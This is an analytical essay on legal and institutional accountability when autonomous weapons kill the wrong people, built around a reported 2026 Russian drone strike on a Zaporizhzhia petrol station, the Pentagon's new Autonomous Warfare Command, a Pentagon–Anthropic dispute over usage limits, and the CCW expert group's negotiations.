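On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has eleven combatant commands and last added one in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Each armed service would set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

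The plan was still at an early stage in December. An internal memo set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president the Pentagon's choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congressional support looks tenuous, according to the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Vincent reports that if Congress doesn't act, officials expect Hegseth to delegate whatever powers he already has.

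The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by quickly building and sustaining affordable unmanned systems. The mission statement doesn't cover who answers for an attack. The command would probably affect the early steps of the imaginary mission most, because it would help decide what to build, how to buy it and how to train people to use it. A regional commander's forces would presumably still choose the area and launch the drones.

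Putting these early decisions under one four-star officer gives investigators one person to question. If a drone destroyed an ambulance because nobody had tested it on ambulances covered in mud, they could ask that officer why the test wasn't done. At present, the Army, the programme office and the testers might each refer them to the others.

But the same arrangement could weaken testing. National Law Review reports that a Senate committee's bill for a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, would give it authority over operational tests. An officer whose main task is to field drones quickly and cheaply would then also oversee the tests of whether they are ready. The directive gives the Pentagon's director of operational testing a separate role in evaluating autonomous weapons, and that separate role would matter more if the bill passed.

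### Naming one officer

The American rules give many people duties, but they don't name one person who must explain a particular attack to the outside world. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australia's defence policy goes further by giving every function that uses AI a named "Accountable Officer", who answers for what the function does and for the results. Nobody may pass that accountability to a machine. Accountable Officers can delegate authority down the chain of command, but they must document every delegation and any transfer of accountability to another Accountable Officer.

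If the twenty drones were Australian, the file might show that one officer was responsible for the recognition software until March, when a successor took over, and that the brigade commander was responsible for its use on the day. This record would save investigators a lot of time. It would also help because the officer who accepted a risk during procurement has often moved to another job by the time something goes wrong.

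Naming an officer for each function doesn't settle who is responsible when a failure involves more than one function. The officer for the recognition software could say that it met its specification and that nobody should have used it on a busy road. The officer for the mission could reply that nobody told him the software confused muddy ambulances with armoured vehicles, and both might be right. One of the named officers should therefore be responsible for checking that the functions work together in the mission's conditions, and should have to sign off before launch.

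An officer who is named on a form as responsible for a weapon but has no power over it can also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for what the weapon does. The army should therefore let the officer read the test results, question the engineers and impose a shorter time limit before accepting the role, and let them refuse it.

The November 2024 version of the United Kingdom's rules, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website. The wider British framework aims for meaningful human control through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles include the sentence "clear human responsibility shall apply". These phrases describe how people should be involved, but an investigator couldn't identify the responsible person from them alone.

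The Pentagon does name individuals when it wants something done quickly. In the January memo, Hegseth required a "single accountable leader" for each of seven priority AI projects. One project tests new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons, and another builds AI agents to help with battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. The leaders must demonstrate progress every month, and officials measure how fast they deliver. People tend to improve at what they have to answer for, so the Pentagon can expect faster projects. It could use the same method for safety by also requiring each leader to report wrong attacks and near misses.

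### Can the supplier refuse?

A company that supplies software for a weapon knows a great deal about how it fails but stands outside the chain of command. In 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed whether such a company may set limits on how the military uses its product.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens. NDTV reports that the company insisted the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted no such limits, and Hegseth's January memo had called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services. On 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch, he directed the department to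 label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted the "any lawful use" terms.

Anthropic's exact limit is unclear. Human Rights Watch describes it as excluding weapons that select and attack targets with "no human involvement". The mission with the twenty drones would involve many people, so that limit might permit it. But no person would make the final decision to attack a particular vehicle, so the mission would break the limit as NDTV describes it. Horowitz complained about this confusion when he criticised the company's use of the term "fully autonomous weapons".

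The Pentagon's best argument is about who should make military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A commander can't answer for a mission if a supplier can change or disable the software during it. Trump's June memorandum turned this concern into policy. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on modifications also helps the maintainer keep the software that flies the same as the software that the testers examined.

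Anthropic's best argument is that people would later blame a company for selling software to identify targets if it believed the software would misidentify too many of them. Matthias thought that manufacturers might be responsible for selling a risky machine without proper warnings, and a refusal to sell is the strongest warning a company can give. The argument is limited because Anthropic knows its model better than it knows the battlefield. The Pentagon might have tested the complete weapon in ways the company never saw, or the alternative might be a less accurate weapon.

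Refusing to supply a model is also different from interfering with it during a mission. If a company turns down a contract, the Pentagon can buy from another supplier, and commanders know what they have before they make a plan. If a company disables a model while drones are in the air, it makes a military decision without having to answer for the soldiers who may die. The government has good reason to prevent such interference, but that doesn't justify punishing a company for openly refusing in advance.

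The memorandum also strengthened the government's position against reluctant suppliers by requiring agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The break with Anthropic was not yet complete, since an NDTV report from the same month still described the company as a provider of AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran.

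If an "any lawful use" contract prevents the supplier from setting limits, the Pentagon's testers and approving officials have to judge whether the software is good enough for each mission, because a use can be lawful even when the software is too unreliable for it. They have to find the software's weaknesses themselves, and they can't do that well unless the contract also obliges the supplier to disclose every serious failure it knows about.

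## What happens in law when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

When an army won't disclose how its weapons fail, investigators have to work from the wreckage. Ukrainian specialists did so after Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that nobody had been steering the drone.

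### What investigators found

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of the Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. The drones, a cheap model called Molniya, carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. One minicomputer was unencrypted, so the experts could read the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, as well as code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

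The experts inferred that an operator had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it would choose its own target, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded.

A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chooses its own target, because the drone could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The drone's model doesn't settle the question either. Eight days later, a drone that prosecutors provisionally identified as a Molniya killed a man driving in the Kharkiv region. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road* took the precise hit on a moving car as a sign that somebody was piloting the drone live.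 The case for autonomy in Zaporizhzhia therefore rests mainly on the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian experts' description. Reporters saw two unexploded drones, but the newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that she added "if the findings are confirmed", a condition The Insider leaves out. None of these reports names the officer who chose the petrol station or says what that officer knew about the people there.

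### Did anyone commit a war crime?

Suppose the Ukrainian account is right. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack linked to an armed conflict, that the target was civilian, and that the accused intended it to be, but does not have to prove that anyone died.

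Article 30 of the statute sets the general standard for intent. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted this as requiring virtual certainty, so somebody who knowingly runs a risk of killing civilians doesn't necessarily intend to kill them.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who pointed out that the drone's operators chose no victim, thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably where nobody can observe it. That seems right, but it may not describe this attack. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and an army may attack it only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Software that recognises propane tanks can't determine whether a station meets those conditions, which depends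 partly on who buys the fuel.

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) write in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an attacker might rely more on technical indicators for an object that is military by nature, such as a base, than for one that becomes military through its use. The petrol station could be military only through its use, so somebody had to judge it before the launch. If that person knew that only civilians used it and sent the drone anyway, he directed an attack at a civilian object. It makes no difference that the software would have picked the tank, or that the drone hit a building first.

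His best defence would be that he thought the Ukrainian army refuelled there. This isn't absurd, because the city is less than twenty kilometres from the front. If he honestly believed it, he didn't intend to attack a civilian object, and the prosecutor would need a different charge. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The drone struck in the afternoon and injured nine people besides those it killed, according to PRM.UA's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. Anyone who plans to blow up propane at a working petrol station in the afternoon should expect to kill people. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the accused expected this and that the Russian army stood to gain little from the attack.

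The other attacks that day are also evidence. The head of the regional administration said the Russians had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* (2026). These attacks make it less believable that one station was hit by an innocent mistake, but they would also fit a campaign against the army's fuel supply.

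The engineers who trained the software could be guilty too. The Rome Statute punishes people who assist a crime, for example by providing the means, but only if they do so for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who only suspected how the army would use the software probably lacks that purpose. An engineer who picked out propane tanks in photographs of city petrol stations, at the request of the unit that planned to attack them, would find it harder to deny having that purpose.

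Ukraine has accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the court can try Russians for crimes there, but Russia doesn't hand over suspects. Ukraine can also prosecute them itself, and its courts can try defendants in their absence, but prosecutors must first identify someone to charge. Irtafax reports that the authorities opened a war-crimes case, but doesn't make clear whether it concerns Zaporizhzhia or the wider attack on the country that day.

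### When the subordinate is a machine

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Its basis is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 86 does not excuse a superior who had information that should have enabled him to conclude that a subordinate was going to commit a breach, but who didn't take all feasible steps to stop it.

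Article 28 of the Rome Statute turns this into a form of criminal liability. For a military commander, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime;
2. the commander knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it to the authorities;
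4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

The appeal of treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate and its commander as the negligent superior is that "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. Gerald Mako argues both for and against this approach in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). He first says that command responsibility fails because it was made for human hierarchies and presupposes effective control over subordinates. Later he calls it a key mechanism and says that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious, foreseeable targeting defects can be liable for a war crime.

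His first position is closer to the text. A drone can't commit the crime that the first element requires, because it has no intent. A commander can prevent its next attack by changing the software, but he can't punish the drone or refer it to a prosecutor. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, which they would be doing if they called a machine's error a crime.

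Command responsibility still matters, because autonomous weapons have human crews. If a crew sends drones to petrol stations that it knows only civilians use, the crew commits the crime. The colonel above them is also liable if he should have known and did nothing. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. A colonel who had read reports of earlier strikes on civilians could hardly claim that the July attack surprised him.

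The officer who orders the launch directs the attack himself, using the drone as his weapon, so existing law on committing or ordering a crime covers him even if he isn't a negligent superior. Prosecutors would have to prove his own intent, which is harder than proving that he should have known about someone else's crime. But the weapon's autonomy is no defence if he chose a civilian target.

### What the state owes

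A state is responsible for an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in 2001, and most lawyers consider it binding custom. The rule has no general requirement of intent or negligence, although a particular obligation may include one.

Attributing the deaths to a state is simple when its soldiers launched the weapon. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the state answers through the commander's decision to deploy it. The commander is an organ of the state, so his conduct counts as the state's even if he disobeyed orders. Nobody needs to work out whether the machine acted for the state. Nobody may even need to find out which officer was careless, if one of them clearly was.

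The harder question is whether anybody breached an obligation. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can call off a drone that has no radio link. That doesn't make every such drone illegal, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But the duty to minimise civilian harm covers the choice to use a weapon that can't be recalled, and an army that uses one where civilians come and go should have to show that it had no safer way of destroying the target.

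States disagree about how the law treats malfunctions. Bo and colleagues report that the United States told the Geneva talks in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such" (IHL is the law of war). Switzerland had said in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunction. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Switzerland was also referring to unlawful acts, and its statement doesn't define when a malfunction is one.

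A state can plead force majeure, which excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but not a failure in design. The Commission's rules also deny the excuse to a state that assumed the risk of the event. A lawyer for the victims could argue that an army assumes that risk when it launches software whose errors it can't predict. No court seems to have decided this for an autonomous weapon, and the argument might be too broad, since armies also know that some of their ordinary shells will go astray.

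A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation, but the money can be hard to collect. The claim belongs primarily to Ukraine, not to the families, and most international courts can't hear a case against Russia without its consent. Ukraine's Supreme Court held in 2022 that Russia has no immunity from such claims in Ukrainian courts, but courts elsewhere may refuse to enforce Ukrainian judgments. The families can also submit claims to the Council of Europe's Register of Damage for Ukraine, which records losses but can't pay for them.

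### Reviewing the weapon beforehand

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, and Bo and colleagues don't count the duty as customary law, which would bind every state. American policy requires a legal review anyway.

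Reviewers have to ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, which it is if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. They also have to consider how the army intends to use it. A drone that attacks propane tanks might pass review for use against a fenced army depot if somebody confirms each site, but it shouldn't pass for use against any petrol station in a city.

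International law gives reviewers little guidance on method. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 percent of the time is indiscriminate, and whether it should be compared with a human. They doubt that anyone can answer in the abstract. How the weapon fails also matters. Missing five tanks in a hundred wastes time, but mistaking five ambulances in a hundred for tanks kills their crews. Most experts agree that a weapon should be reviewed again after any change that affects how the law applies to it, but they haven't settled how to recognise such a change.

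Drones that fly in groups need a further check. Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes three ways of combining their decisions. In one, the group attacks only when every drone's own targeting threshold is met. In another, the operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, so no single drone's conduct reveals whether the attack was lawful. In the third, one drone leads and the rest follow, so anyone who deceives the leader deceives them all. Oktenli wants Article 36 reviewers to say, before the group flies, where a human makes a judgment under each arrangement. Press reports don't reveal whether the six drones over Zaporizhzhia coordinated.

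A state that skips the review breaches the protocol even if the weapon never hurts anybody. In principle, this gives victims a claim that doesn't depend on what happened in the last seconds of the weapon's flight. But governments seldom publish their reviews, and without agreed standards a state can call almost any internal memo a review.

### Discipline and lawsuits

Military discipline covers carelessness that isn't a war crime. An American service member, for example, can be punished for dereliction if he had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he wanted to hurt anyone.

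The American air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows what can happen in law when an attack kills the wrong people. In October 2015, an aircraft crew looking for a building held by the Taliban attacked the hospital instead, killing 42 people. The military's investigation found breaches of the law of war and the rules of engagement, but no war crime, because the crew hadn't known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and nobody faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent inquiry but never got one. Discipline probably reached more people than a trial would have, including some who weren't on the aircraft, but the military chose the penalties for its own mistake.

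A lawsuit against the manufacturer would avoid that conflict of interest. In an ordinary product claim, the victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The Nvidia computer in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no defect. Nvidia says it doesn't sell this civilian part in Russia, but resellers do, as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also notes. According to The Insider, Nvidia says it can't track each device after sale. Ukrainian intelligence later found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

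The families could instead claim that the company was negligent in letting its products reach Russia. They would have to show what it could reasonably have done to keep a cheap part that shops sell to students out of Russia. The developers of the targeting software are more obvious defendants, but they are presumably in Russia.

Victims of American weapons face different obstacles. Families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the US government and companies that built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected all the claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the contractors. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor also isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them,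 and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition at least gives companies a reason to disclose such dangers. Mako points out that even if a case can proceed, the system's design and training data may be classified.

### Three versions of the attack

Changing the facts of a case shows which legal routes depend on intent. In each version, a commander sends a drone to a petrol station, and the drone, which has no radio link, kills three civilians.

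In the first, he knows that only civilians use the station and wants to frighten people out of the city. In the second, he believes that army trucks refuel there, but his information is weeks old and he doesn't update it. He also knows from tests that one drone in five crashes into nearby buildings. In the third, the army has taken over the station, observers have just confirmed that no civilians are near it, and the drone has passed demanding tests. A part with a hidden flaw breaks, and the drone falls on a bus stop a kilometre away.

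| Route | Intends to hit civilians | Reckless deployment | Unforeseeable malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by the commander | Yes | Doubtful at the International Criminal Court, possible elsewhere | No |
| Command responsibility of his superior | Yes, if the superior should have known and did nothing | Only if the commander committed a crime | No |
| State responsibility | Yes | Yes, for failing to take precautions | Probably not |
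| Military discipline | Yes | Yes | No, unless an inquiry finds neglect |
| Claim against the manufacturer | Weak, since the drone did what he wanted | Possible if the maker hid the fault | Good on the facts, if a court will hear it |

The second version is the hardest for criminal lawyers. A one-in-five chance of a crash is far from virtual certainty. Bo and colleagues also note that international law has no agreed definition of the crime of indiscriminate attack and doesn't make failing to take precautions a crime. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a stricter view in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo. It held that "wilfully" attacking civilians under Additional Protocol I includes doing so recklessly. A national court could follow that reading, but prosecutors would still have to prove that this commander was reckless about whether he was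 attacking civilians, and not just careless about his information.

The number of drones also matters. If each has a one-in-five chance of crashing into a building and the crashes are independent, a wave of six has a 74 percent chance of at least one crash, and a wave of twenty has a 99 percent chance. A commander who launches twenty can hardly say he didn't know a drone would hit a building. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor would still need to persuade the court to treat the wave as a single attack and show that the commander knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive.

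### Is the gap about machines at all?

In the third version, the families' only recourse might be a claim against a manufacturer, and the courts may refuse to hear it. The same would be true if a flawed part in an ordinary missile had killed their relatives. Pacholska uses cases like this to argue that the gap is in how the law treats honest mistakes, and that artificial intelligence doesn't create it.

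Pacholska imagines villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a military base. An automated defence system flags them as a threat. The villagers ignore the warnings, so the commander asks his sentries, who look and agree that the group is hostile. He authorises fire. If he could not feasibly have done more to check, Pacholska thinks he broke no rule, and so neither did his state. It makes no legal difference whether the software or the sentries misled him. In her second variant, a fully autonomous system fires without anyone confirming the target. That is a breach, because somebody could have checked, and the state is responsible through the commander who deployed the system.

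Pacholska's argument depends on a disputed reading of the rule that forces must distinguish civilians from combatants. Some lawyers think an attack on civilians breaks the rule whatever the attacker believed. She finds modest support for the view that the rule prohibits only intentional attacks on civilians. In 2005, a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia declined to find Eritrea liable for shelling that destroyed civilian property, because the evidence didn't show an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also interpreted the rule as requiring intent. If the attacker's belief doesn't matter, the state in her first variant did break the law, and the gap is smaller than she thinks.

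Pacholska is probably right that machines don't create this gap, but they can cause more deaths to fall into it, because every base that uses the software shares its hidden errors. Each commander might act reasonably, in which case no state would owe anything for the deaths. After the first few deaths, though, repeating the mistake would no longer be reasonable, and an army that kept using the software would be in breach of the law.

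The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). A tort is a wrong for which someone must pay compensation even if it isn't a crime. She argues that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as shooting down an airliner, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Nobody could then be punished under criminal law, and she doesn't want to lower its standards to change that. Instead, the state that used the weapon would be liable for serious violations of the law of war, even if no person was guilty of a crime. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all weapons and proposed that states pay for civilian harm even when the attack was lawful.

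The wider version deals better with the third petrol station, where it's doubtful that there was any violation. It also avoids giving armies a financial reason to choose a less accurate ordinary weapon, whose victims they would otherwise not have to compensate. Liability without fault already exists for satellites. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation partly under the treaty that establishes this liability, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

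But the Soviet Union wasn't at war with Canada. A state that is bombing a city has little reason to pay its inhabitants, and states that expect to fight wars have little reason to sign a treaty that would make them pay. States sometimes pay without a treaty. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims of the Vincennes shootdown, while refusing to accept legal liability. Under Crootof's scheme, the families would have been owed such money instead of waiting eight years for a settlement between governments. A rich state could choose to pay rather than take more care, which is a reason to keep criminal trials and discipline as well. Crootof intends her scheme to complement criminal law, so a commander who chose a civilian target could still be prosecuted.

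Pacholska suggests a smaller change, for future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation. The law could treat such a weapon as an agent of the state, so that its conduct counted directly as the state's. Victims could then establish a breach without showing that the commander did wrong. She thinks trying the commander in a military court would sometimes be unfair, especially if a complex weapon had passed its review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. Her proposal solves the attribution problem, but a court would still have to decide what an honest mistake means for a machine that has no beliefs.

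### What an investigation needs

The three versions of the attack would leave similar wreckage, so investigators need other evidence to establish which one happened. The most important evidence is the order, which names whoever chose the station and records when they decided. The intelligence reports this person had read show whether they believed the army used the station. Without these records, a prosecutor can only infer intent from the pattern of attacks.

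The mission file holds the coordinates, search area and target types that somebody entered before launch. If the order named an army depot but the file contains the coordinates of a civilian petrol station, someone may have entered the wrong coordinates. Investigators also need the exact version of the software. Ukraine's unexploded drones are valuable for this, but an expert would have to show that the drone that killed three people ran the same version. A record of who collected and later handled each part would help answer the objection that someone had tampered with the memory.

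Test records show what the army could have foreseen. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly failed to get around a building, so an investigator would want to know how often that had happened in trials and who had received the results. If such crashes were common, the commander's choice of a target next to a building looks reckless. If they were very rare, a sudden loss of power is a more likely explanation, and motor logs could confirm it.

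According to Oktenli, a good log of the software's decisions would record when the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to its identification and what that was based on, when each step happened, and whether the identification changed back and forth before the attack. The army should store the log so that nobody can alter it afterwards. Even in an unaltered log, the entries could all be consistent but wrong if the enemy had spent weeks feeding the drones false data, so investigators also need an independent source, such as video from another aircraft.

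In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has the drone's hardware, while the orders and test records are presumably in Russia. Ukrainian investigators may therefore be able to prove how the drone worked but not who sent it, unless they obtain intercepted messages or a prisoner from the unit talks. An army investigating its own drone holds all the documents, but the drone may have destroyed itself and the people with the documents may be the ones under investigation. Before each mission, the army could deposit a copy of the order, the mission file, the software and the test report with an office outside the unit.

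## Would the proposed international rules require an accountable person?

No treaty obliges an army to deposit such records or to name the person who sent a weapon. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, most recently in a group of experts set up by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The attack in Zaporizhzhia is a fair test of the proposed rules. Ukrainian investigators know a lot about the drone, but the public doesn't know who chose the petrol station, and a rule that requires an accountable person ought to help identify them.

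### The principle of 2019

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. One holds that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and that states should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle. Another calls for accountability under international law, including through a responsible chain of human command.

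Under these principles, an officer can't blame the software. But it doesn't follow from a machine's inability to be accountable that some human is. Sparrow agrees that machines can't answer for a death, and concludes that sometimes nobody can. The principles don't address his argument.

The proposed rules also leave open which human must answer, to whom, and with what evidence. Their reference to the weapon's life cycle brings in engineers, testers and procurement officials as well as officers, but they don't specify who answers for what. Russia could accept the rules in full while saying only that its armed forces take responsibility for their weapons.

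### From the December draft to the September text

The *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), is more specific. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. States should have a human assess the legal obligations, and should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

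The draft says that states "must ensure individual accountability", including through a responsible chain of human command. They must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war.

The word "individual" matters because it means a state can't just accept responsibility as an institution. The list of limits also helps, because somebody has to decide how long a drone will search and what it will look for, and an investigator can ask who that was. But the draft doesn't require anyone to record that person's name, and the investigation is internal. Russia could investigate the Zaporizhzhia attack, discipline an officer and tell nobody outside the army.

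"Context-appropriate" can also be interpreted broadly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations in 2025 whether the term allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If a drone has no radio link, people can control it only before launch.

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Much of the argument was over whether to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". A machine transcript of one debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), gives the reasons. Israel thought people could easily read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control of a weapon in operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the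 mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom said that human mechanisms were only some of the controls the law might require. Panama wanted to keep the concept of human control because it helps determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked the negotiators to put "human" before both "control" and "judgement".

The word order probably matters less than this suggests. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the proposed text made clear that humans exercise the control. If the control is a timer, an investigator can still ask who set it.

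An Irish proposal would have made more difference. It would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. A drone with no antenna could hardly meet that requirement, so whoever decided to launch it would have had to answer for that decision, whatever the drone hit. Singapore objected that continuous control contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. This is a good objection in the case of a ship's air-defence gun, but a weaker one in the case of a drone that flies to a petrol station.

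Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were mandatory. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, while Canada said the measures weren't cumulative obligations. If a time limit is optional, an investigator can't treat its absence as a breach.

The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Delegates discussed the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares the December draft with descriptions of the adopted elements by the chair, the delegates and Human Rights Watch.

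| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular the law of war | International law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
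| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limits and effects | Its use and anticipated effects can be understood |
| Accountability | Individual accountability, a chain of command, internal investigations | Measures on responsibility and accountability, but France says their practical implementation still needs work |

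Removing design and development makes it harder to trace responsibility to engineers. A commander may answer for choosing the petrol station, but someone else decided that the software should look for propane tanks.

The duty to investigate may also have become weaker. When the chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he said that one of its last paragraphs now contained only what was necessary, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. He probably meant the paragraph on the duty to investigate, because the December draft ends with that duty.

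Even the adopted wording may commit states to very little. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day's meeting, Türkiye put on record that "control and human judgement" sets no new legal standard and that "must" only reflects obligations a state already has. France had also reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty.

### Four missing words

Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organization says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

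Negotiators had removed these requirements once before. An earlier draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December draft omitted this, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. The four requirements were back by July, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). On 3 September the chair was apparently still trying to keep them in the text. He said he had added clarifications because some delegations didn't regard the paragraph's terms as agreed terms in the law of war, or as having a shared interpretation.

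The objection has some merit. Nobody has settled what counts as an explanation of a neural network's decision, and an army could meet a vague requirement with software that produces plausible but false reasons. But "predictable" and "reliable" are ordinary engineering terms, and testers can at least measure how often a drone hits the wrong target under stated conditions.

A predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable drone would give investigators of the Zaporizhzhia attack much of the evidence they would need. Test results would show how predictably and reliably it worked, a log would record what led to the attack, and an expert could say why the software headed for one object rather than another.

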